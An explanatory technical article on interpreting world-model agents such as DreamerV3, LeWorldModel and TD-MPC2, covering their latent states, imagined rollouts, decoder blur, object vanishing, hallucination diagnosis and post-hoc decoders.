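# Interpreting the latent states and imagined rollouts of world-model agents

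## What a world-model agent computes and which parts can be inspected

A world model is a learned network that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions of an agent in it. A world-model agent trains its policy (the network or procedure that selects actions) on predicted experience, compares predicted outcomes when choosing an action, or does both. Engineers have built such agents for video games, simulated bodies and robot arms, partly because training inside a model reduces the practice needed in a real environment that may be slow, expensive or dangerous.

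Most world models compress each observation into a latent state, a vector or set of tokens that summarises the present situation, and predict the next latent state from the current one rather than predicting images. To work out what the agent expects from these unlabelled numbers, an inspector has to know which network produced them, what information the training objective made that network keep, and which other networks use them as input. All three differ a good deal between designs.

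"World model" also has a looser sense. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which contain a dynamics function that can run forward by itself, from implicit ones, which are large networks that hold predictive regularities but have no separable dynamics function. An inspector can run and examine predicted futures only with an explicit model.

### One observation inside DreamerV3

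DreamerV3 is a convenient specimen because so many later agents copy or modify it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, presented it as a single algorithm for more than 150 tasks, and as the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which consists of six networks:

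$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{(sequence model)} \\
z_t &\sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) && \text{(encoder)} \\
\hat z_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t) && \text{(dynamics predictor)} \\
\hat r_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat r_t \mid s_t) && \text{(reward predictor)} \\
\hat c_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat c_t \mid s_t) && \text{(continue predictor)} \\
\hat x_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat x_t \mid s_t) && \text{(decoder)}
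\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $s_t$ the pair $(h_t, z_t)$, and $\phi$ the weights of all six networks. An equals sign marks a fixed computation, $\sim$ marks a random draw, and a hat marks a prediction.

When a Minecraft agent turns its back on a pool of lava, the new frame no longer shows the lava. The sequence model computes the recurrent state $h_t$ from the previous state and the previous action, without using the new frame. This state is the agent's memory, so any trace of the lava that survives is in $h_t$. The encoder then takes $h_t$ and the frame and outputs a probability distribution, from which the agent draws the stochastic state $z_t$, a vector of discrete choices. The dynamics predictor outputs a distribution over the same choices from $h_t$ alone. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) calls the dynamics predictor's distribution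 the prior and the encoder's the posterior.

The pair $s_t$ is the latent state, and the sequence model and dynamics predictor together make up the transition model. The reward predictor reads the latent state and estimates the immediate reward. The continue predictor estimates whether the episode goes on, and the decoder redraws the frame. Two further networks, outside the world model, read the same state:

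$$
\text{Actor: } a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \qquad \text{Critic: } v_\psi(R_t \mid s_t), \qquad R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}
$$

The actor is the policy. The critic estimates value, which is the total discounted future reward $R_t$. The discount factor $\gamma = 0.997$ makes later rewards count slightly less.

The actor and critic take $h_t$ and $z_t$ directly as input and don't use decoded images, so removing the decoder after training would not change the agent's actions. A decoded image is evidence about the state, but only indirect evidence about which information in the state the actor uses.

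The training loss determines what the state has to hold. One part of it trains the decoder, the reward predictor and the continue predictor to match what the agent recorded. Two other parts pull the prior and the posterior together:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)
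\end{aligned}
$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats what is inside it as fixed. The dynamics loss therefore moves the predictor toward the encoder, while the representation loss makes the encoder's states easier to predict, at a tenth of the weight. Alone, these terms would favour a state that is easy to predict because it holds almost no information. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues switch both terms off when the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so training concentrates on the reconstruction and reward terms.

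*MuDreamer* (2024), which describes a Dreamer variant without reconstruction, explains that the pixel reconstruction loss forces all information about the observations through the model's hidden state. DreamerV3's hidden state is therefore likely to carry much of what the frame showed, including scenery irrelevant to the task.

Other architectures can replace the recurrent part. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs DreamerV3 alongside TWISTER, which uses a transformer instead, and R2I, which uses a structured state-space model. These replacements hold memory in a different internal form, so a tool written for a single recurrent vector may not work on them.

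### How a rollout leaves observation behind

An imagined rollout is a sequence of latent states that the transition model produces alone, with no new observations. The encoder has no frame to work on, so the agent uses the dynamics predictor's draw in place of the encoder's:

$$
\text{observing: } z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \qquad\quad \text{imagining: } \hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t)
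$$

During imagination, the dynamics predictor takes the encoder's place and everything else stays the same. Starting from a state that the encoder computed from a recorded frame, the actor samples an action, the sequence model produces the next $h$, the dynamics predictor predicts $\hat z$, and the reward and continue predictors take the result as input. The cycle then repeats. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the WorldModelLens inspection software, defines imagination for world models in general as this same recursion, with the learned prior replacing the encoder.

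DreamerV3's rollouts are short. The prediction horizon is 16 steps, and the critic stands in for all that comes later. Training computes a return for each imagined state by working backwards from the end of the rollout, where the return is simply the critic's estimate:

$$
R_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma c_t\big(v_t + \lambda\,(R_{t+1}^{\lambda} - v_t)\big)
$$

where $v_t$ is the critic's estimate and $\lambda$ sets how much weight goes to the imagined rewards rather than to that estimate. The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor learns to make an action more probable when its return exceeds the critic's estimate, and less probable when it falls short. A diamond forty steps away can enter this calculation only through the critic, as part of a predicted total, and no amount of decoding will turn that total into a picture of a diamond.

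A rollout is also a sample. In *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) started four rollouts of their model, IRIS, from one frame of the Atari game KungFuMaster in which only the player was visible. The number and types of opponents differed across the rollouts. Any one of them, viewed alone, would have looked like a definite prediction of which opponents would appear.

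DreamerV3 uses its rollouts during training. Hafner and colleagues state that it picks actions in the environment by sampling from the actor "without lookahead planning". Anyone who freezes a deployed DreamerV3 agent mid-game and runs the transition model forward is therefore performing a computation that the agent did not perform when it chose its action. Whether the imagined future influenced that action has to be tested by experiment. The encoder and sequence model still run at every step, because the actor needs $h_t$ and $z_t$.

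### Predicting representations instead of pictures

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) drops the decoder. LeWorldModel, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper of the same name, has just two networks, an encoder and a predictor (the usual name for the transition model in this family):

$$
z_t = \mathrm{enc}_\theta(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}_\phi(z_t, a_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2
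$$

The loss is the squared distance between the latent state the predictor gives for the next observed frame, $o_{t+1}$, and the latent state the encoder computes from that frame. Both are vectors of 192 numbers in the same space, so they can be compared directly, without a decoder to turn them into images.

The argument for predicting latent states rather than pixels is that much of an image is not worth predicting. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the predictable path of a moving object with the exact position of each blade of grass in a field, which a pixel loss still trains the model to predict.

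There is an obvious way to cheat. If the encoder maps every frame to the same vector, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse. In DreamerV3 the decoder rules it out, since a decoder cannot redraw different frames from one constant. A JEPA needs some other safeguard, and LeWorldModel adds a penalty:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{LeWM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)
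$$

SIGReg projects a batch $Z$ of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and penalises departures from a Gaussian distribution along each. The penalty is therefore high for a collapsed encoder, whose latent states are nearly identical. Its default weight $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in Dreamer's return) is 0.1.

V-JEPA 2's loss sums the absolute differences between predictions and targets instead of squaring them. The targets come from a slowly moving average of the encoder, with a stop-gradient applied. In the first training stage, the model predicts hidden patches of video rather than the next frame. It trains on more than a million hours of footage, without actions. Assran and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train an action-conditioned predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video.

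The change may make the state cleaner, but the loss doesn't require the state to keep colour or texture, so a missing detail can mean either that the model failed or that it worked as intended. There is also no built-in way to view the state, so Maes and colleagues had to train a decoder afterwards to see their model's rollouts.

These agents do use rollouts to act. LeWorldModel receives a goal image $o_g$, encodes it as $z_g$, and searches for the actions whose predicted end state lies nearest:

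$$
a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2
$$

The search samples many candidate action sequences, rolls each one forward to the horizon $H$, keeps the best and samples again around them. The agent executes only the first few actions of the best sequence, then plans again from a new observation, because prediction errors accumulate over long rollouts. An inspector who decodes the winning rollout is examining something the decision procedure computed and scored. The search uses no reward predictor or critic, and the preference comes from whoever supplied the goal image.

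TD-MPC2 sits between the two designs. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train it with a squared latent-prediction loss of the JEPA kind, but add losses for reward and value, so that the state answers to the task. At each step a planner looks for the action sequence with the highest predicted return,

$$
\gamma^{H} Q(z_{t+H}, a_{t+H}) + \sum_{h=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{h} R(z_h, a_h),
$$

where $R$ is the reward output and $Q$ the value output, and executes its first action. A small policy network, the policy prior, proposes some of the candidates. That network learns on latent states that the model has itself rolled forward, so in TD-MPC2 rollouts serve both training and action selection.

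### World action models

World action models are robot models that generate future video, or its latent form, together with actions. A person can watch the generated video, but the latent form consists of unlabelled numbers that have to be interpreted. LeWAM (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) is a JEPA of the latent kind. It learns next-state prediction jointly with flow matching over actions, a method that turns random noise into an action by learned steps. Fu and colleagues report 89.7% success on contact-rich tasks, against 28.6% for earlier JEPAs in visual planning. The trained model can run directly as a policy, or as a planner that samples actions and evaluates them with its latent dynamics. The same weights can therefore need different explanations, because describing an action as the result of comparing possible futures fits the planner but may not fit the policy.

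### What each design leaves open to view

IRIS turns each frame into a small number of discrete tokens and predicts the next frame's tokens with a transformer. Its policy reads the decoded frames, so an inspector can see the same images the policy receives. DIAMOND, introduced by Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, generates the next frame directly in pixels by removing noise step by step. Alonso and colleagues list greater insight into the model and agent as an advantage of working in image space. This advantage is partial, because DIAMOND's policy is a recurrent network with its own memory, and the frames do not show what that memory has kept.

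Dreamer 4 looks similar to DreamerV3 from the outside but works differently inside. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train a tokenizer, which encodes and decodes video, and then a transformer that predicts the tokenizer's representations. To turn this model into an agent, they add "agent tokens" that carry the task. These tokens can attend to everything else in the transformer, but nothing else can attend to them, so the task influences the predicted future only through the actions. The policy and reward heads take the output of the agent tokens as input, while the decoder takes the frame representations. Anyone who inspects Dreamer 4's imagined frames is therefore looking at a rendering of different representations from the ones the policy uses.

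| Model | Decoder | Reward or value output | Policy | What rollouts serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes, trained with the world model | Reward predictor and critic | Actor network, reads $h$ and $z$ | Training |
| Dreamer 4 | Yes, in the tokenizer | Reward and value heads | Policy head, reads agent tokens | Training |
| IRIS | Yes, in the frame tokenizer | Reward prediction and value network | Network, reads decoded frames | Training |
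| DIAMOND | None needed; it predicts frames | Separate reward model; value head | Network, reads frames | Training |
| TD-MPC2 | None | Reward and value outputs | Planner, with a policy prior | Both |
| V-JEPA 2 (as V-JEPA 2-AC) | None in the training objective | None; a goal image instead | Planner | Action selection |
| LeWorldModel | None in the training objective; post-hoc decoder for viewing | None; distance to a goal image | Planner | Action selection |
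| World action models | None in LeWAM's objective; the video kind outputs frames | Neither in LeWAM's objective | In LeWAM, an action generator, alone or with a planner | In LeWAM, action selection when it plans |

The models in the table that have a decoder from the start use their rollouts for training, while most of those that consult rollouts when they act don't produce images of them. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, arranges many of the same models on a spectrum from faithful reconstruction to task-relevant compression, and argues that a state is better when it preserves what its role requires, not necessarily the most information.

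### Four questions

An inspector can try to recover facts from a single latent state, such as where an object is or whether there is lava behind the agent. Decoders and probes provide different kinds of information about the state. A probe is a small model trained to predict a named variable from the frozen state.

An inspector can use the transition model to find out what the agent expects, either by running it forward and reading the result or by waiting for the next observation and measuring the surprise. Surprise is the gap between the latent state the model predicted and the one it encodes after the observation.

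A DreamerV3 state must contain enough information to reconstruct the sky in an image, whether or not the actor's output depends on the sky. Kim lists it as an evaluation mistake to treat representation probes or video prediction as evidence about planning, because a state can support accurate prediction and still lack distinctions that matter for control. To find out what the agent uses, researchers need to intervene by deliberately changing the state and checking whether the action changes too.

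Explaining why the agent chose one action over another requires answers to the other three questions and a standard of preference. Where that standard is found varies by agent, as the table shows. In LeWorldModel, it is the distance to a goal image, which the inspector can look up. In TD-MPC2, it is a predicted return that the planner computes for each candidate. In DreamerV3, the critic's estimates shaped the actor during training, but the agent can act without using them, so the reason for a choice may lie in rollouts that nobody recorded.

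## Rendering an imagined rollout with the agent's own decoder

DreamerV3 does not save the imagined rollouts it uses to train its agent, but anyone with the trained networks can generate new ones from any moment of play and decode them into video. The video is the most direct view of what the agent predicts. It is also easy to misread, because the decoder adds its own errors and a badly wrong prediction can still decode into a clear image.

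### The procedure

1. Feed the agent a run of real frames, with the actions that accompanied them, so that $h$ builds up a memory of the scene.
2. Stop the frames. At each further step, pick an action, compute the next $h$ and draw $\hat z$ from the dynamics predictor.
3. Decode each pair $(h, \hat z)$ into an image.
4. Go back to the last real frame and repeat with fresh random draws.
5. Run the same actions in the environment and put the real frames beside the decoded ones.

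*SafeDreamer* (2023), which applies Dreamer-style world models to safe reinforcement learning, gives its model 25 frames of context and then predicts 45 steps from the action sequence alone. In one of its tasks, crates that had not yet come into view appear in the predicted frames. A single video can't show whether such a crate is a good prediction or an invention, which is why the last two steps of the procedure are needed.

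Repeating the rollout shows which parts of the model's prediction stay the same and which vary. In the four IRIS rollouts of KungFuMaster, the opponents differed from one rollout to the next but the player did not.

The choice of actions in step 2 depends on the question. If the actor chooses them, the video shows what the agent predicts will happen if it keeps acting as trained. Recorded actions allow a comparison with real frames. Actions picked by hand show what the agent predicts would happen if it did something else, and this use is the riskiest. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the world models of five Atari agents (DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM). The rollouts looked consistent under the agents' own policies, but all five models failed visibly under a controller trained separately on the real game.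 For example, DreamerV3 lost the ball, Simulus reversed it for no reason, and STORM responded wrongly to the controller's actions. Lu and colleagues judged the videos by eye and trained each agent only once. Still, an agent's policy and world model train together, so a consistent video under that policy is weak evidence about what the model would predict for other actions.

The comparison in step 5 only works if the imagined and real rollouts use the same actions. An inspector can replay any action sequence in a simulator, but on a physical robot can check only the sequence that was executed. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for a robot system that rolls out candidate actions, decodes the results and scores the pictures with a separate value model. Over ten-step rollouts, scores for imagined clips correlated with scores for the real ones at $r = 0.66$.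 Because this system chooses actions by scoring decoded pictures, its decoder is part of the decision process, unlike DreamerV3's.

### Frames the model has seen

The same decoder can also draw the states from step 1, when the real frames were still arriving:

$$
\text{reconstruction: } \hat x_t \sim p_\phi(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t) \qquad \text{open-loop rendering: } \hat x_t \sim p_\phi(\hat x_t \mid h_t, \hat z_t)
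$$

Reconstructions and open-loop renderings can look equally good, but they support different conclusions. A reconstruction is decoded from $z_t$, which the encoder computed with access to the frame. If it is sharp, the state stored the scene and the decoder can render it, but the model has not predicted anything. An open-loop rendering is decoded from $\hat z_t$, which the dynamics predictor produced without the frame.

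An intermediate kind of rollout can be mistaken for a long prediction. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls a rollout "posterior-informed" when the model predicts one step ahead, receives the real frame, and then repeats the process. Fifty frames made this way are fifty one-step forecasts, each corrected by an observation, and they stay close to the truth far longer than a single fifty-step forecast.

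Papers define "open-loop" differently. Many use it for any rollout without new images, but Berger and colleagues reserve it for rollouts with a fixed action sequence, and call a rollout "closed-loop" when the policy picks actions from the imagined states. A useful caption would therefore state when the real frames stopped and what chose the actions.

### Blur and missing objects

Dreamer's decoder learns by maximising the likelihood of the recorded pixels. If that likelihood is a Gaussian of fixed width, this amounts to minimising squared error, and the picture with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all frames compatible with the state:

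$$
\hat x^*(s) = \arg\min_{\hat x}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 \,\big|\, s\big] = \mathbb{E}[x \mid s]
$$

Suppose a state leaves it open whether a ball is on the left or the right, with equal probability. The best picture under this loss contains two balls at half brightness, a scene that never occurs in the game. An inspector should take it to mean that the state does not settle the ball's position. (The decoder may also just be weak, in which case reconstructions will be blurred too.)

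The average covers only what $s$ does not determine. If the random draw of $\hat z$ already determines left or right, each decoded frame is sharp and the uncertainty appears as differences between rollouts. A single video without blur therefore doesn't show that the model is certain.

Averaging also makes small objects disappear. A ball of 2 by 2 pixels in a 64 by 64 frame covers 4 of 4,096 pixels, or about 0.1% of the image. If the ball's pixels have the value 1 and the background 0, leaving out the ball adds 4 to the squared error. An error of 1/32 in every pixel adds the same amount, since $4{,}096 \times (1/32)^2 = 4$. Making a barely visible correction to the whole image therefore reduces the error as much as drawing the ball, even though the game depends on the ball.

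Uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be in any of ten places that don't overlap. If the decoder draws it sharply in one of them, the loss is 0 when the guess is right and 8 when it is wrong, because the decoder has both missed the real ball and drawn a false one. The average is 7.2, whereas drawing an empty court gives a loss of 4. The lowest average loss, 3.6, comes from drawing a smudge at a tenth of full brightness in each of the ten places, which also looks like an empty court to a viewer.

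Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, named this failure "object vanishing" and traced it to the encoder. They argue that the error signal from a small object is so weak that the encoder never learns to encode it, so the object is missing from the state as well as from the picture. Their decoder-free variant beat Dreamer on five simulated robot tasks in which Dreamer loses objects. This is consistent with their explanation, but the variant also added random cropping and a linear dynamics model, which they found indispensable.

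Lu and colleagues changed the loss instead. They added a term that averages the squared error over the ball's pixels alone,

$$
L_{\text{CGSReg}} = \frac{\sum_p m_p (x_p - \hat x_p)^2}{\max\big(1, \sum_p m_p\big)},
$$

where the mask $m_p$ is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. In the example above, omitting the ball costs 0.001 as an average over the frame and 1 in this term, before weighting. With it, DreamerV3's ball stayed visible and rebounded from the paddle. Policies trained entirely on images from the frozen model also improved, from an average of −19.2 to −13.4 on Pong's scale of −21 to 21. The remedy requires someone to know beforehand which object matters.

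An object can also go missing for part of a rollout. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) shows a 64-step robot rollout in which the grasped object is absent from steps 28 to 40 and reappears in the basket. The state may have kept the object while the decoder left it out, or the model may have lost the object and filled in a typical ending. The video is compatible with both explanations, so it doesn't show that the model expected the object to cease to exist.

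Models that sample their frames avoid some of this. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, trained a deterministic squared-error predictor and a diffusion model on the same Atari data, then used a separate network to detect reward events in the generated frames. In Pong, it found 35% of the true events in the deterministic model's frames and 77% in the diffusion model's. The figures were 9% and 94% in Freeway, a road-crossing game, but only 7% and 23% in Breakout. The deterministic model did worse despite receiving more training updates. Allowing an error of eight steps recovered few of its missing events, so most had not just shifted to a nearby step.

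### Finding the stage that failed

A hallucination is a predicted or rendered future that looks plausible but does not match what would happen. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, start from the three operations that produce every rendered frame: encoding, transition and decoding. Each can fail independently, and an early fault spreads to later stages.

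The failures they describe don't correspond one-to-one to the three networks. In "perceptual" hallucination, the encoder–decoder pair gets the scene wrong before any prediction. In "action-marginalized" hallucination, the action has little effect on the transition model's predictions, so the rollout is a plausible video that the agent doesn't control. In "scene-diverging" hallucination, a rollout of many steps produces something physically impossible, such as a Pong ball that teleports back into play after a point. An inspector can tell these failures apart by adding one operation at a time.

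| Check | Sign of trouble | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Encode a real frame and decode it at once | The picture already differs from the frame | Encoder or decoder |
| Train a probe for the missing detail on the same state | The probe recovers the detail | Decoder; if the probe fails, more likely the encoder |
| Predict one step, then again with actions shuffled between examples | The error hardly changes | Transition model, which ignores actions |
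| Roll forward many steps under the recorded actions | Early frames match, later ones don't | Transition errors that build up |

The first check is the easiest to skip, because a wrong reconstruction may still be sharp. Hansen and Wang describe a maze that was not in their model's training set. The decoded frame showed the agent and the goal in the right positions, but the walls were those of another maze, which was in the training set. Anyone who looked only at the later rollout would have thought the agent was moving through walls because of an error in the transition model.

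Their retraining experiment shows that the distinction matters. They retrained only the transition model on ten unseen tasks, using 50 trajectories of random actions per task, and the rollouts were still 11.3 decibels worse in image similarity than a baseline that just repeats the last frame. When they also retrained the encoder and decoder, the rollouts were 2.7 decibels better than that baseline.

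*IntPhys 2* (2025), a test of video models' grasp of physics, describes a less certain case. In reconstructions by Cosmos, a video world model from NVIDIA, a small ball fades after a few frames, though it is still visible in the input, and it does not return in the prediction. The paper suggests that Cosmos's tokenizer loses small objects, but calls this speculative. The paper also cut the video's frame rate drastically to suit the model, which may have contributed.

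Running these checks requires real frames for comparison. Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals that a model can produce on its own. The first decodes a predicted state, encodes the picture again and measures how far the result has moved. The second measures how much a prediction shifts during the final denoising steps, and the third how much predictions differ between random seeds. All are divided by the amount of motion in the scene. Tested over 200 tasks, they identified those with ignored actions or diverging scenes with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.94. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a true case above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

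That result is less impressive for diverging scenes, where the amount of motion alone scored 0.93. The signals also don't identify the stage. All three correlate about equally with the same rollout error, and the re-encoding signal, though designed for perceptual faults, was the best at detecting ignored actions. A high value is a reason to distrust the video and go through the table.

Hansen and Wang attribute all three failures to sparse training data, and their maps show errors concentrated near the edges of the region the data covers. The evidence comes from one 350-million-parameter reproduction of Dreamer 4 on simulated tasks, but it suggests that a rendered future deserves less trust when the agent is somewhere it has rarely been.

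### Sharp frames of the wrong future

Liu and Tang found that pixel error was a poor guide to which imagined frames caused errors in a rollout's total reward. They tested 44 combinations of game and world model, starting each rollout from 36 real frames and continuing for 60 steps under recorded actions. They read the total reward off the generated frames, then replaced selected steps with the real frames and measured how much of the error in that total disappeared. Replacing the few steps around a reward or the end of an episode removed a median of 70% of the error, compared with 17% for the same number of random steps and 15% for the steps with the largest pixel error. The frames around rewards and episode ends were rendered about as well as the others but showed the wrong outcome.

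So an inspector should first check whether the predicted point was actually scored or the predicted contact actually made. This check doesn't catch every error. In Boxing, DIAMOND's frames implied a return of 6.67 when the real return was 2.31, and most of that error came from steps when nothing was actually scored.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) shows such an error in a rollout through a point maze. Its world model, DINO-WM, predicts the states of a frozen image encoder and has a decoder used only for inspection. The decoded frames match the real ones at first. By step 17, the imagined agent is in a part of the maze that the real agent never visits, though the predicted state is still plausible on its own.

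MEND, their detector, works on the latent states directly. It uses a second network $s_\theta$, trained on pairs of real consecutive states. Training adds random noise $\varepsilon$, scaled by $\sigma$, to the second state of each pair, and the network learns which push would remove it, given the first:

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\ \sigma^2 \Big\lVert s_\theta(z_{t+1} + \sigma\varepsilon \mid z_t, \sigma) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} \Big\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{D} = \lVert s_\theta(\hat z_{t+1} \mid z_t) \rVert^2
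$$

A large push ($\mathcal{D}$) on a predicted state means that the prediction is far from the states that normally follow $z_t$. The network needs no examples labelled as hallucinations. Each state has 196 tokens, which correspond to image patches, so the size of the push on each token gives a map of where the image is wrong.

Alrasheed and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if its error was in the larger half. MEND's AUROC was 0.80 in an environment called Wall and 0.69 in the point maze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple Gaussian model of valid states. It located errors better in the maze, with an average precision of 0.87 per token, where chance is 0.50. Deep in a maze rollout, a fifth of the tokens account for over 80% of the total error. The same network can push a prediction back toward valid states, but one correction reduced the error by only 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in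 the maze.

The map is more useful than the alarm for reading a rollout. With an AUROC of 0.69, the alarm ranks a good prediction as more suspicious than a bad one about three times in ten. It also ignores the action, so it can flag a state that could not follow from the present one, but it cannot reject a possible state that a different action would have produced. Both test environments are deterministic. In a stochastic environment, Alrasheed and colleagues' labelling would count a valid alternative future as an error.

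Another common safeguard is to train several transition predictors and distrust the rollout when they disagree. Berger and colleagues tested this on Dreamer's RSSM with four simulated bodies and five predictors. Their rollouts lasted 50 steps, about three times the length of DreamerV3's training rollouts. They replayed each rollout's actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the imagined ones. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the position error kept growing.

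Berger and colleagues attribute the growing gap between disagreement and error to attractors, regions of latent space that are well covered by training data and toward which rollouts drift. Once an imagined state is in such a region, the five predictors agree about the next step because they were trained on many similar states. Their agreement concerns only that step and doesn't indicate whether the real body would be near the imagined state. Berger and colleagues measured the gap directly, but their evidence for the attractors is a set of two-dimensional projections, which they call qualitative.

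Imagined rewards were also systematically too high, apparently because a trained agent performs well in the familiar regions. If a decoded rollout shows a simulated cheetah stumbling and then running smoothly, the model may therefore be returning to familiar states more than predicting a recovery.

This appears to conflict with Hansen and Wang's result that disagreement between random seeds predicts hallucination. But the two studies used different models and measurements. Hansen and Wang compared sequences and whole tasks with one another, while Berger and colleagues tracked disagreement step by step as the error accumulated. Disagreement could well identify the tasks a model handles badly and still fall to normal levels late in a rollout that has gone wrong. Anyone who wants to use the late frames has to compare them with real frames under the same actions.

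## Fitting a decoder to a model that has none

A JEPA has no decoder, so anyone who wants to see its latent states as pictures has to train one. The usual method is to freeze the world model, encode many recorded frames, and train a new network to reconstruct each frame from its latent state. Because the world model is frozen, training this post-hoc decoder doesn't change the latent states. But they weren't trained with the decoder, so they may lack much of the information needed to reconstruct a frame, and the decoder will still fill in every pixel.

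Maes and colleagues fitted a decoder to LeWorldModel to view its rollouts. DINO-WM's decoder is also used only for inspection, because its planner, like V-JEPA 2-AC's, compares latent states and doesn't use decoded images.

### Regression and diffusion decoders

The simpler choice is a regression decoder $D$, which outputs one picture per state and minimises the squared error:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(z) - x \rVert_2^2
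$$

A decoder fitted to a trained world model, like Dreamer's decoder, blurs details that the latent state leaves open because it averages over the possibilities, but an undertrained decoder also produces blur. Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, trained decoders on the frozen latent states of LeWorldModel and of a DINO-WM variant, and saved the reconstruction of one held-out frame at several points during training. The reconstructions became more accurate while the latent states stayed the same. Anyone who had stopped training early would have wrongly concluded that the world model was missing details that the decoder had not yet learned to reconstruct.

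A diffusion decoder learns to remove noise from images, with the latent state as a guide. Its output has to look like a real image, so where the state lacks a detail, the decoder puts in a plausible one. The representation-conditional diffusion model (RCDM) of Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent is a decoder of this kind. Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, give its training objective as

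$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCDM}} = \lVert h_\omega(x + \varepsilon,\; s_x) - \varepsilon \rVert ,
$$

where $x$ is an image, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $s_x$ is the frozen representation of the image, and $h_\omega$ is the decoder. The decoder has to work out which noise training added. When the noise is heavy, the noisy image gives little away and $s_x$ becomes the main clue to what lies underneath, so the decoder learns to rely on it. To draw a new state, the inspector starts from pure noise and lets the decoder remove it in steps. Other starting noise gives another picture of the same state.

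Suppose a state records which row of the screen a ball is in but not which column. A regression decoder draws a faint streak along the row. A diffusion decoder draws a crisp ball at one point in the row, and at another point if the noise changes. Each crisp picture looks more informative than the streak, but the ball's column does not come from the state. The inspector therefore draws many samples from one state and treats only what they share as recorded in it, which here is the row.

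Many samples are needed because a few can agree by chance. If a state doesn't record which of two equally common directions a bird is facing, three samples will still all show the same direction one time in four, but ten will do so only about one time in 500.

Samples decoded from the same state can also agree because of the training images. If every frame of a game contains the same wall, every sample will show the wall, whatever state the decoder receives. An inspector can rule this out by also decoding the states of other frames. A feature that stays the same across samples from one state, but changes when the state changes, must have come from the state.

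Assran, Duval and colleagues applied RCDM to I-JEPA, a still-image forerunner of V-JEPA. I-JEPA's predictor receives the encoding of the visible part of an image and outputs one vector for each hidden patch. RCDM's samples for a hidden region showed the same kind of object part in the same pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, but differed in fine detail and background.

However, Assran, Duval and colleagues averaged the patch vectors into a single vector before giving it to the decoder, and averaging can destroy information about which patch contained what. A detail that varies between samples is therefore missing from the average, but it may still have been in the predictor's patch vectors. Features that the samples share are safer evidence, because any information in the average was also in the patch vectors.

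They also decoded the encoder's own representations and compared them with those of MSN, a model that learns to give altered views of an image the same representation. The MSN samples varied more, including in the pose, size and even number of objects. Comparing two models under one kind of decoder is more informative than judging either alone, because it shows that the decoder can reproduce pose when the representation supplies it. (The two encoders also differed in size, so the training method may not explain the whole contrast.)

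### Keeping the surroundings from the decoder

Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, faced another problem with V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA is trained to predict representations of the hidden regions of video clips, with about 90% of each clip hidden on average. A diffusion decoder that could see the visible regions might continue a road or an arm across the gap by itself, and the result would look coherent even if V-JEPA had predicted nothing useful.

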